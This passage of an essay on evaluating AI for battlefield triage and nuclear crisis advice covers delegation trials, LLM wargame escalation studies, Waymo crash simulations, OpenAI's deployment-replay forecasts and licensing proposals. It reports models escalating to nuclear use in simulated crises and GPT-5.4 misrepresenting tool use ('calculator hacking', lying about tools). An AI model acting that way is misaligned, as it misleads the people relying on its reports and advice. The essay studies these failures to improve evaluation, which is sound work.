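The programme's researchers have a reasonable reply to much of this. McVay and colleagues describe their goal as AI "beyond competence", which suggests that a system should be medically competent before anyone adjusts its priorities. If several choices are medically acceptable, the choice between them will depend on someone's priorities. An AI without a profile still favours some patients over others, but nobody has measured which ones. A profile at least lets a commander see the priorities and object to them.

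The programme's researchers also argue that some decisions leave no time for a human to check the AI. Smith and colleagues give the example of the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, after which one hospital received more than 200 gunshot victims and a small team had to sort them. They see an urgent need for AI that can act without supervision when a delay of seconds would do too much harm. This is a good argument for having such a system ready, but it also makes it more important that the system deserves the trust people give it, since nobody will be there to catch a mistake. DARPA says in *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) that it wants AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so", but the delegation experiments measure only whether people are willing.

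Researchers could test for foolish trust by taking an AI that matches a medic's priorities, giving it a hidden medical defect, such as misreading infants' breathing rates, and seeing whether she still delegates to it. If she does, her willingness to delegate is poor evidence that the system is safe. The test should also include a few cases with a clear right answer, to show how often an AI that matches her priorities makes plain errors.

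### The British trial

In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a similar trial in Colchester and at Brize Norton, using DARPA's methods. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the trial measured merit focus, affiliation focus, and how much weight medics give to the length and quality of a patient's remaining life. Participants responded to scenarios on a desktop computer, then worked through simulated mass-casualty events in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities either matched or clashed with their own, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

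Hiding this was a sensible way to separate the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about machines. But it also meant that participants were deciding whether to trust what they thought was a colleague. Someone who would delegate to a like-minded medic may refuse to delegate to software that makes the same decisions. Dstl had not published results when it described the trial in March 2026, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way.

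### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Triage experts can learn from real patients, but nobody has a comparable record for nuclear crises, so researchers study simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

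In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classifies as tactical nuclear use. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war broke out in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which became all-out war under a rule that simulates accidents by randomly raising the level.

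Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go to the highest level. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the model reached that level by accident both times, and that the game ended before it could respond. The objection is fair, and Payne says plainly elsewhere that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war.

The 95 percent figure may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Payne counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher levels are threats to attack cities. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the figure as the share of games with nuclear threats.

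The rules of the game rewarded escalation. Whichever side chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The most serious threats counted in full only after someone had crossed the nuclear threshold. Some scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, players read that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A person who wanted to win might have escalated too, but Payne had no human players to compare with the models.

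Another set of crisis games suggests that such details matter. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes two versions in which the players set their own goals. In both, the two nuclear powers resolved the crisis without going to war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons.

Payne replies that the rules can't explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently under them. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Differences between models are better evidence than the overall rate. But GPT-5.2's behavior also changed with the scenario. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne can't be sure the deadline caused this, because the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways,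 including how desperate they made the situation sound.

### Ninety-five percent or two percent?

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got a result that looks like the opposite of Payne's. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, though the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

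Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's figure is per game, and in an average game two players made about 31 choices over about 16 turns. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would include at least one. The models, the rules and the way events built up over a game could account for the rest. Quoting either number without its unit will mislead people.

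Jensen and colleagues had no answer key, so they looked at what changed the answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different weapons and policies rather than bias. It is harder to defend a model that gives different answers to the same question. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

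An examiner can see that inconsistent advice is a problem without knowing the right answer, because a president can't rely on advice that reverses depending on when an aide asks for it. Consistent advice may still be bad, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their multiple-choice format left out answers the models would otherwise give. The delegation experiment with the medics had no such check. When "None of the above" was added to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 percent of their answers on escalation and 39 percent on other topics. Usually they proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them. In arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the list proposed cooperating on certain conditions. An examiner who offered only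 "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" would have recorded a firm position that the model had not taken.

### Humans are in a game too

In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated crisis between the United States and China to national security experts and to language models that are now old. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by the scenario's wording. Jensen and colleagues say the game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the experts would have held back from using nuclear weapons.

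Another 2024 study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, had no human players. In each game, a single model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, played all the countries, according to Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

A comparison with experts is useful because it separates the effect of the game from the effect of the player. If experts also launched nuclear strikes in nearly every one of Payne's games, the rules would explain most of the launches. But the experts' choices can't be treated as the correct answers, because the experts know that nobody will die and none of them has had to make the decision in reality.

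The historical record is of little help in scoring these decisions. No great-power crisis since 1945 has ended in nuclear use, which may show that leaders are deeply reluctant to use these weapons. But Payne suggests that the record may also suffer from survivorship bias, because we have seen only crises that ended without nuclear use and perhaps never one with enough pressure to overcome that reluctance. There are also few cases. If historians counted 20 serious crises and treated them as independent, the record would still be compatible with a risk of nuclear use of up to 14 percent per crisis.

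Without a record from real crises, a simulation can't support an estimate of how often a model would start a nuclear war, and staying calm in every game doesn't show that a model would stay calm in a real crisis. Failures are more informative because a single one can refute a general claim. When GPT-5.2 is restrained in one scenario and resorts to nuclear weapons in another, that refutes the claim that it is always restrained. Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues use simulation in this limited way in *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*. They designed their prototype to flag strategies with a hidden risk of escalation, and say that it can't identify good ones.

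These games also leave out the person an AI would be advising. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use AI to support decisions. A leader might ignore an adviser that keeps recommending nuclear threats, or gradually come to see such threats as normal. To find out, researchers would have to put people through the same crisis with and without the AI's advice and compare their decisions.

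## How well simulated results have predicted real performance

In medicine, driving and everyday conversations with AI models, researchers have compared simulated results with what happened afterwards. They cannot do this for nuclear crises, which leave no record to check a simulated result against.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result predicts how the test-taker later performs. Researchers measure it by comparing test results with later real performance. For the triage assistant, such a comparison would be evidence about the sixth claim in the chain.

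It is hard to measure how well a test predicts performance, partly because people who fail usually don't get the job, so nobody learns how they would have done it. Suppose that test scores and later performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all candidates for a licence. If both follow a bell curve and the examiner passes only the top half, the correlation among those who passed will be about 0.33. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. A test that kept out every dangerous candidate but was useless for ranking the rest would show no correlation in a study of licence holders, even though it had served its purpose. Studies of AI systems have the same problem, because developers usually repair or abandon a system that does badly in testing.

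Fatal mistakes are rare. If one medic in 500 makes a fatal mistake in a given year, a researcher who follows 1,000 medics for a year can expect two such mistakes, too few to tell whether medics who scored low on the simulated test make more of them. Researchers therefore study more common outcomes, such as complaints, injuries or offensive messages, and hope that these correlate with deaths.

### Complaints about Canadian doctors

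In the 1990s the Medical Council of Canada introduced a clinical skills examination with 20 simulated cases. In each case, the candidate spends 5 or 10 minutes with an actor playing a patient while a doctor marks the candidate. Candidates get separate scores for gathering information, communicating, and solving the medical problem, which they do in writing after seeing the patient.

Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed the 3,424 doctors who took Canada's national clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and were licensed in Ontario or Quebec. Up to 2005, the provincial regulators investigated and upheld 696 complaints against them. About 17 percent had at least one upheld complaint.

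The quarter of doctors with the lowest communication scores had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for the highest-scoring quarter. After adjustment for sex, specialty, province and country of training, a drop of two standard deviations in score was associated with 38 percent more complaints (95 percent interval, 18 to 61 percent). A drop of that size is roughly the difference between a candidate who beats 84 percent of the others and one who beats 16 percent.

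This is unlikely to be due to chance, but the score is a poor guide to any one doctor. The 853 doctors in the lowest quarter had 236 upheld complaints between them, so at least 617 of them, or 72 percent, had none. Refusing licences to all 853 would have prevented only about a third of the complaints, because the other 460 were about doctors with higher scores.

The scores for gathering information and solving problems did not predict complaints, even those about quality of care. Complaints were predicted by one part of the ordinary written examination, which asked only about the critical decisions in each case. A score two standard deviations lower on that part went with 51 percent more complaints overall and 77 percent more about quality of care. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that this part worked because its writers had picked the points where doctors tend to make mistakes that affect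 patients. An examiner may therefore learn more from a written test of such decisions than from a lifelike test that leaves them out.

Range restriction was mild in this study. Only 230 of the doctors had failed at their first attempt, and because the examination was new, 52 who never passed still got a licence. The Medical Council of Canada (2009) reported that clinical scores among these doctors spanned about seven standard deviations. But some weak candidates were missing from the study, because the researchers couldn't trace 8.6 percent of the 6,677 people who took the examination. Those people averaged 437, compared with 518 for the rest.

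The link between communication and complaints is probably stronger than the study found, because the examination measured communication unreliably. It used only three or four cases, and the communication score's reliability averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfectly consistent). Tamblyn and colleagues estimated that examiners would need 10 to 14 cases to pass or fail anyone on communication, and the council has since increased the number of cases.

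A bigger weakness is that complaints are a poor measure of fatal errors. None of the 696 complaints led to an immediate loss of licence. Upheld complaints were more than twice as common among doctors in Ontario as among those in Quebec, a wider gap than between the best and worst communicators. Ontario's doctors are unlikely to have been twice as bad, so the difference probably has a lot to do with how patients complain and how regulators respond. Patients also notice rudeness more easily than a missed diagnosis, so a charming doctor who overlooks a tumour may never get a complaint.

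### Performance on real patients

In a 2015 meta-analysis, Brydges and colleagues pooled 33 studies, with 1,203 participants in all, that compared health professionals' scores in a simulation with their work on real patients.

| Compared with the simulated score | Studies | Pooled correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the professional did | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| How long it took | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
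| How the patients fared | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 |

If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means about 67 percent of the people in the top half in the simulator are also in the top half at work. For a correlation of 0.24 the figure is 58 percent, and the interval for patient outcomes includes zero. Some weakening is expected even with a good simulation, because a patient's recovery also depends on the illness and on other staff.

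Most of these studies tested doctors in training. Mixing beginners with people who are nearly qualified can make the correlation higher than it would be among candidates who are all about to get a licence. This is the opposite of the effect of range restriction. Brydges and colleagues concluded that some well-studied simulations could replace assessment at work for certain procedures. That seems right, but it is much easier to find out whether a surgeon can do a routine procedure than how she will handle an emergency she meets once in a career.

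### Seventy-two fatal crashes, run again

Engineers at Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, studied whether their software would have avoided fatal crashes that human drivers had not. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. It excluded crashes that had no usable records or involved only vehicles or roads that the software wasn't built for, which left 72.

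The engineers used police records to reconstruct how each vehicle had moved. They replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software and simulated the crash. Where two suitable vehicles had collided, they replaced each driver in turn, which made 91 simulations in total. They ran each one five times and kept the worst result.

| Driver that the software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
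|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected move led to the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to react | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind. Waymo announced the results in *Replaying real life* (2021), writing that the software had "completely avoided or mitigated 100%" of the other crashes.

The 52 out of 52 result is less impressive than it sounds, because the study compared the software only with drivers who had been in a fatal crash. Many of them had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned in front of oncoming traffic. The software never had to brake hard or swerve, because it stopped at the light, stayed in its lane or waited for a gap. A sober, attentive person would probably have avoided most of these crashes too.

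The 39 simulations in which the software had to react are a harder test, though it avoided 20 of those crashes without an emergency manoeuvre. A follow-up study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, made a fairer comparison by putting a model of a human driver into the same kind of situation. The model copied the Waymo car's behaviour up to the moment of danger, so the study compared only their emergency reactions.

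Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They ran one reconstruction of each crash, though a small change in timing might have turned some near misses into collisions. They generally left out other traffic and simulated the sensors at their average performance. Most importantly, every case began with a human mistake, so the simulation could not include crashes that the software would cause, and a car that sometimes stopped suddenly on an empty road could still have got a perfect score.

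### What happened on the road

Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from its published percentages.

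| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Injury, vehicles crossing at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

In the 2021 simulation, the software avoided every crash with a pedestrian and avoided or reduced the severity of every crash at an intersection, but could do nothing about being hit from behind. Results on the road fit this pattern. Crashes with pedestrians and at intersections have nearly disappeared, while rear-end crashes make up about half of those with injuries. This is only modest support for the simulator, because it was predictable without a simulation that a car waiting at a red light can't do much about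 the driver behind it.

The road record can't confirm more than that, because the 2021 study didn't forecast the number of crashes per million miles. The study was also about fatal crashes, while the most serious category in the road record combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. The cities and the software have also changed since 2021. The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the streets they use, but that evidence doesn't depend on the simulation.

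Waymo made both measurements itself, which is a reason to check its method. Its crash data come from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and it publishes a list of the crashes so that others can repeat the analysis. The figures for human drivers come from police records, adjusted for the streets where Waymo drives most.

The most disputable adjustment adds crashes that nobody reported to the police, which Waymo estimates are 32 percent of injury crashes. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 percent lower. The count of three serious crashes is small, but the top of its 95 percent interval is about nine, still 85 percent fewer than 58. The count may also miss a few crashes, because Waymo lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time, but it would have to miss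 dozens to reverse the result.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has gone further than Waymo did in 2021 by writing down forecasts and checking them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
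2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another AI model, the grader, check each reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as harassment, invented facts or lying about having used a tool.
4. Use the share of replies with each kind as the forecast.
5. After the release, have the same grader check real replies from the new model.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts before looking at the real results, which they measured over two weeks, starting a week after the release.

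OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The published figures for GPT-5.4 are consistent with that median, but the errors vary a lot. Here are 6 of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed | Previous model |
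|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Self-harm content | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Invented facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

A median error of 1.5 is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because predicting that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like the previous model would have given about the same error. OpenAI's researchers had registered the hypothesis that their simulation would be more accurate overall than this forecast, and the data did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better among the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in 8.

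Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, compared with seven for the lazy method. All five were too low, which is the more dangerous error when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Up or down?

A developer may care less about the exact rate than about whether the new model will be worse than the old one. OpenAI compared its forecasts of this change with forecasts from its existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases.

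| Changes in the real rate | Simulation right | Existing tests right |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation was right about 12 of the 13 large changes, or 92 percent, and it is reasonable to care most about large changes. But nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. The developer has 27 forecasts, of which about three-quarters will be right, and can't tell which ones belong to the more reliable group. The one large change that the simulation got wrong was in sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall of about a third and the real rate rose by about two-thirds.

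OpenAI registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The simulation's advantage over the existing tests in estimating rates was not statistically significant with the first set. It was significant with the second, but became borderline after the team corrected an error that had put those tests at a disadvantage.

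### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this about 21 times as often as the simulation had predicted. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 generate new replies in its own earlier conversations, so that any remaining difference had to come from the simulator. They found that most of the largest errors came from the simulator. They suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated these replies and the software that serves real users. They estimate that with a perfect simulator, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

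The simulation did better at discovering calculator hacking than at measuring it. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. OpenAI knows of no other new kind of misbehaviour in these releases, so the search succeeded in the only case available to test it.

Models rarely classify replayed conversations as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.12 percent of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real ones and at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional tests. This is the method's clearest advantage, and it makes sense because everything in a replay except the last reply really happened.

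An AI agent's work is harder to replay because the agent may edit files or send messages, and letting an unreleased model do so on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the responses of the files and websites, using about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When a third model was given a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent.

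Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9 percent of the time, slightly better than chance. WildChat still gives outsiders a rough check on a company's claims.

### From bad replies to fatal ones

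OpenAI's study counted bad replies but did not track whether anyone came to harm. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the results. If it overlooks a kind of dangerous advice, that advice will be missing from both, and the forecast will look accurate.

OpenAI says that replaying chats can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The company therefore uses replay to supplement tests that deliberately provoke failures. Replaying ordinary chats would probably also have missed the 2026 break-ins, which happened during hacking exercises.

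An ambulance service could replay its medics' recorded descriptions to a triage assistant, but it has far fewer records than OpenAI. To rule out a fatal-error rate of 1 in 10,000, the assistant would have to handle 30,000 cases without a fatal error, and a service with 5,000 casualties a year would need six years to collect that many. If the assistant asked whether the casualty's abdomen was rigid, the recording wouldn't contain the answer unless the medic had mentioned it.

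### The three records side by side

| | Canadian doctors | Waymo | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated result | Communication score with actors | Outcome of 91 reconstructed crashes | Rates of 20 kinds of bad reply |
| Real result | Upheld complaints | Crashes per mile | Rates of the same 20 kinds |
| Period | First 2 to 12 years of practice | Driverless miles up to June 2026 | Two weeks |
| How often the prediction was wrong | At least 72% of the lowest quarter had no upheld complaint | Unknown, because there was no forecast of the crash rate | 5 of 20 rates were off by more than a factor of two |
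| Who compared them | Researchers, including staff of the examining body | No formal comparison; Waymo produced both results | OpenAI |

OpenAI's prediction was easier than the Canadian examiners', so these error rates don't show that its simulation is better than their examination. OpenAI predicted how a model would reply a few weeks later to people much like those in the test, and the same grader judged both sets of replies. The Canadian examiners had to predict years of work from a few short conversations with actors, and the outcome depended on patients and regulators as well as doctors.

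None of the three compared simulated results with deaths caused by the test-taker's decisions. The ambulance service would probably have too few such deaths to make that comparison, but it could use the simulation to predict how often the assistant will make common minor mistakes, such as sending a patient with a sprained ankle to the wrong queue, and then count them during the first months of supervised use. If the assistant made ten times as many as predicted, the service would have good reason to distrust the simulation's result on fatal errors too. A matching count would show only that the simulation predicts minor mistakes accurately.

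## What a pass should permit, for a person and for an AI system

Suppose an ambulance service gives the same 300 simulated casualties to a trainee medic and to the AI assistant, and neither makes a fatal error. The service could still reasonably let the medic work alone while supervising the assistant, because it knew different things about them before the test.

### Two identical records

Suppose an unsafe test-taker makes a fatal error in 1 percent of cases and an acceptable one in 0.1 percent. The unsafe one then has a 4.9 percent chance of getting through 300 cases without a fatal error, and the acceptable one has a 74.1 percent chance. Dividing 4.9 by 74.1 gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.066, and the service multiplies its earlier odds that the test-taker is unsafe by this number. The starting doubts below are invented.

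| | Trainee medic | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being unsafe, before the test | 1% | 50% |
| Odds before the test | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds after the test | About 1 to 1,500 | About 1 to 15 |
| Chance of being unsafe, after the test | About 1 in 1,500 | About 6% |
| Expected deaths from errors among 5,000 casualties | About 5 | About 8 |

The figure of 8 is an average of two very different outcomes. If the assistant is acceptable, about 5 people will die from its errors, and if it is unsafe, about 50 will.

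If the service's records show that it trained 1,000 medics and later found ten of them unsafe, it has a reason to begin with a starting doubt of 1 percent about the next medic. Her teachers have also watched her for months and could have failed her at any point. She makes mistakes for familiar reasons, such as tiredness, haste or panic, which examiners know how to look for. A language model may make mistakes that no medic would, so experience with medics is a poor guide to where to look for them.

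People's advantage here is not permanent. An assistant that has sorted casualties well for six other ambulance services may deserve a better starting figure than a medic from an unfamiliar school.

Engineers can justify high initial confidence in ordinary software by showing in detail why it should work. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, someone is 95 percent confident that the software has no dangerous faults. After it runs for a period without failure, that person can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long again. But Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that this multiplier doesn't apply to AI systems, because they come with no such explanation.

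A small remaining doubt can account for nearly all of the risk. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10 percent have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, nearly all of it from the bad models. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had approved before two crashes killed 346 people.

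### What favours the machine

To reduce the doubt about the assistant to 1 in 1,500, the same as for the medic, the service would need about 508 more clean cases. The assistant could answer those in an afternoon, but the medic would take weeks, and would get bored and start to recognise the examiners' habits.

The assistant also doesn't tire, so the service has less reason to worry about the fourteenth hour of a shift. Examiners can give it the same casualty again with one detail changed, and it won't remember its previous answer. If something goes wrong at a real accident, they can replay the conversation hundreds of times, which is impossible with a medic. Anthropic did this after the 2026 break-ins.

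An AI system with a poor starting figure can make up for it with more testing, as long as the doubt is about something the simulator can reveal.

### One fault in fifty ambulances

The service may want to put a copy of the assistant in each of its 50 ambulances. If the assistant has a 6 percent chance of being unsafe, there is a 6 percent chance that all 50 copies are unsafe and a 94 percent chance that none are.

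If fifty medics each had a separate 6 percent chance of being unsafe, about three of them would be unsafe, and the service could expect about 8 deaths from errors in most years. The copies would cause the same number on average, but they would all be safe or all be unsafe, so there is a 94 percent chance of about 5 deaths a year and a 6 percent chance of about 50. They also can't check one another, because they will probably make the same mistakes.

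Shared faults do have one advantage, which is that they are easier to find. If all 50 copies are unsafe, they will make about one fatal error a week between them, and a service that investigates its deaths should notice within a few months. A single unsafe medic who sees 100 casualties a year will make about one fatal error a year, which is hard to tell from bad luck. Engineers can also correct every copy at once, while retraining medics takes a long time. (Medics aren't fully independent either, since a whole class may have learned the same wrong thing from one lecturer.)

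This is a good reason to start with a few ambulances. With five copies, the fault would take ten times as long to appear, but the service could stop after the first suspicious death instead of discovering the problem in every district at once.

### After an update

A medic who passed last year is still much the same person, and what she has learned since has mostly added to what she knew. But a developer can replace an AI assistant overnight, and it was the old version that handled the clean cases.

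Evidence from an old setting can still count in a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how far safe driving in one setting should reassure an assessor about another. In its example, difficult scenarios make up 14 percent of driving in the old setting and 9 percent in the new one, and this difference is the basis for 90 percent confidence that the vehicle will do no worse after the move. An assessor who starts out 80 percent confident in the vehicle becomes 84.4 percent confident after 200 clean scenarios in the new setting. Another 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raise this to about 89.9 percent. After that, more old evidence adds very little, because the assumptions limit how confident it can make the assessor.

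*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions similar work on changes to the software itself, but that work needs some assumption that the update was an improvement. An ambulance service would find that assumption hard to justify from the developer's word alone. It would be safer to repeat the whole test for each version, which is cheap for a triage assistant, and to refuse updates that arrive without notice.

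### A licence for software

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 medical AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A language model that will discuss any illness fits badly into this system. Congress has been considering the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI systems prescribe medicines without a human signing off. Bressman and colleagues suggest licensing such systems roughly the way states license doctors.

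The licence would involve competence tests, continued certification and public discipline. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a regulator could suspend or revoke a model's licence and would keep a public database of disciplined models. While a model had a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for its mistakes. As it gained autonomy in lower-risk tasks, liability would move to the developer. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* adds that clear liability would allow a market in AI insurance.

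Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Bob Wachter and Zeke Emanuel have since endorsed the approach, particularly for systems that set their own goals and act without supervision. Others worry more about delay. The Cicero Institute, which wants faster adoption, argues in its model law, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), that most AI legislation tries to avoid risk and so delays care and leaves patients with unregulated consumer tools. People also disagree about whether doctors should remain in charge at all. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a *JAMA* article arguing that AI alone could provide better care than doctors, including doctors who use AI. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

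The liability rule seems the most useful part of the proposal, because a developer that has to pay for its model's mistakes will think harder before asking for more autonomy. The comparison with doctors is weaker for the examination, because a doctor who passes has also been through medical school and will treat patients under supervision for years before practising alone. A model has only its examination result, and the Oxford experiment showed how little a model's medical knowledge can help real people. A licence for a model should therefore name the version and the tasks it covers, and lapse when the developer changes the model.

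### Widening permission in steps

After qualifying on a new airliner in a simulator, a pilot makes her first passenger flights beside a training captain, who can take the controls. This is a staged release, in which a test-taker's authority grows in steps, with supervision and fresh evidence at each one.

Test pilots treat new aircraft similarly. O'Connor, a former flight test engineer, writes in *The Right Stuff for AI* that they begin in the "heart of the envelope", the conditions in which engineers trust their calculations most. The first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. Later flights go faster, higher or slower in small steps, and the results set limits for ordinary pilots. O'Connor recommends the same approach for AI but admits that an AI system's limits are harder to map and can change as the system learns. The triage assistant might start with a single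 adult with a minor injury, and would handle a motorway pile-up with children only much later.

Hospitals can first run an AI system silently. It receives real patients' records and produces advice that no clinician sees, and researchers later compare the advice with what the clinicians did and what happened to the patients. This removes most doubts about the simulator, because the patients are real, and a bad answer harms nobody. But it can't show how clinicians will react to the advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) mentions an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes in use. A silent trial could miss such a problem if the harm came from what staff did with the alerts.

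Companies testing self-driving cars put a safety driver behind the wheel, ready to take over. This works only while the driver is paying attention, which is hard when the car rarely needs help. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and US crash investigators found that its safety driver had been looking at her phone.

When a supervisor intervenes, nobody sees what the system would have done alone. If the safety driver brakes and nobody gets hurt, the car might have stopped anyway, or it might have killed someone. Salako and Muhammad note that engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened, and that these reconstructions depend on a model and may not be definitive. The evidence from the road therefore still depends partly on a simulator.

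Records of supervised use should also show the type of each failure. An emergency monitor in a car can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real one, and assessors can't tell which happened from a log that lists only "four failures". Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such records cautiously can still reach "dangerously optimistic" conclusions. An ambulance service should likewise record whether the assistant ranked a casualty too high or too low, because the two mistakes have very different consequences.

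### Do supervisors catch dangerous advice?

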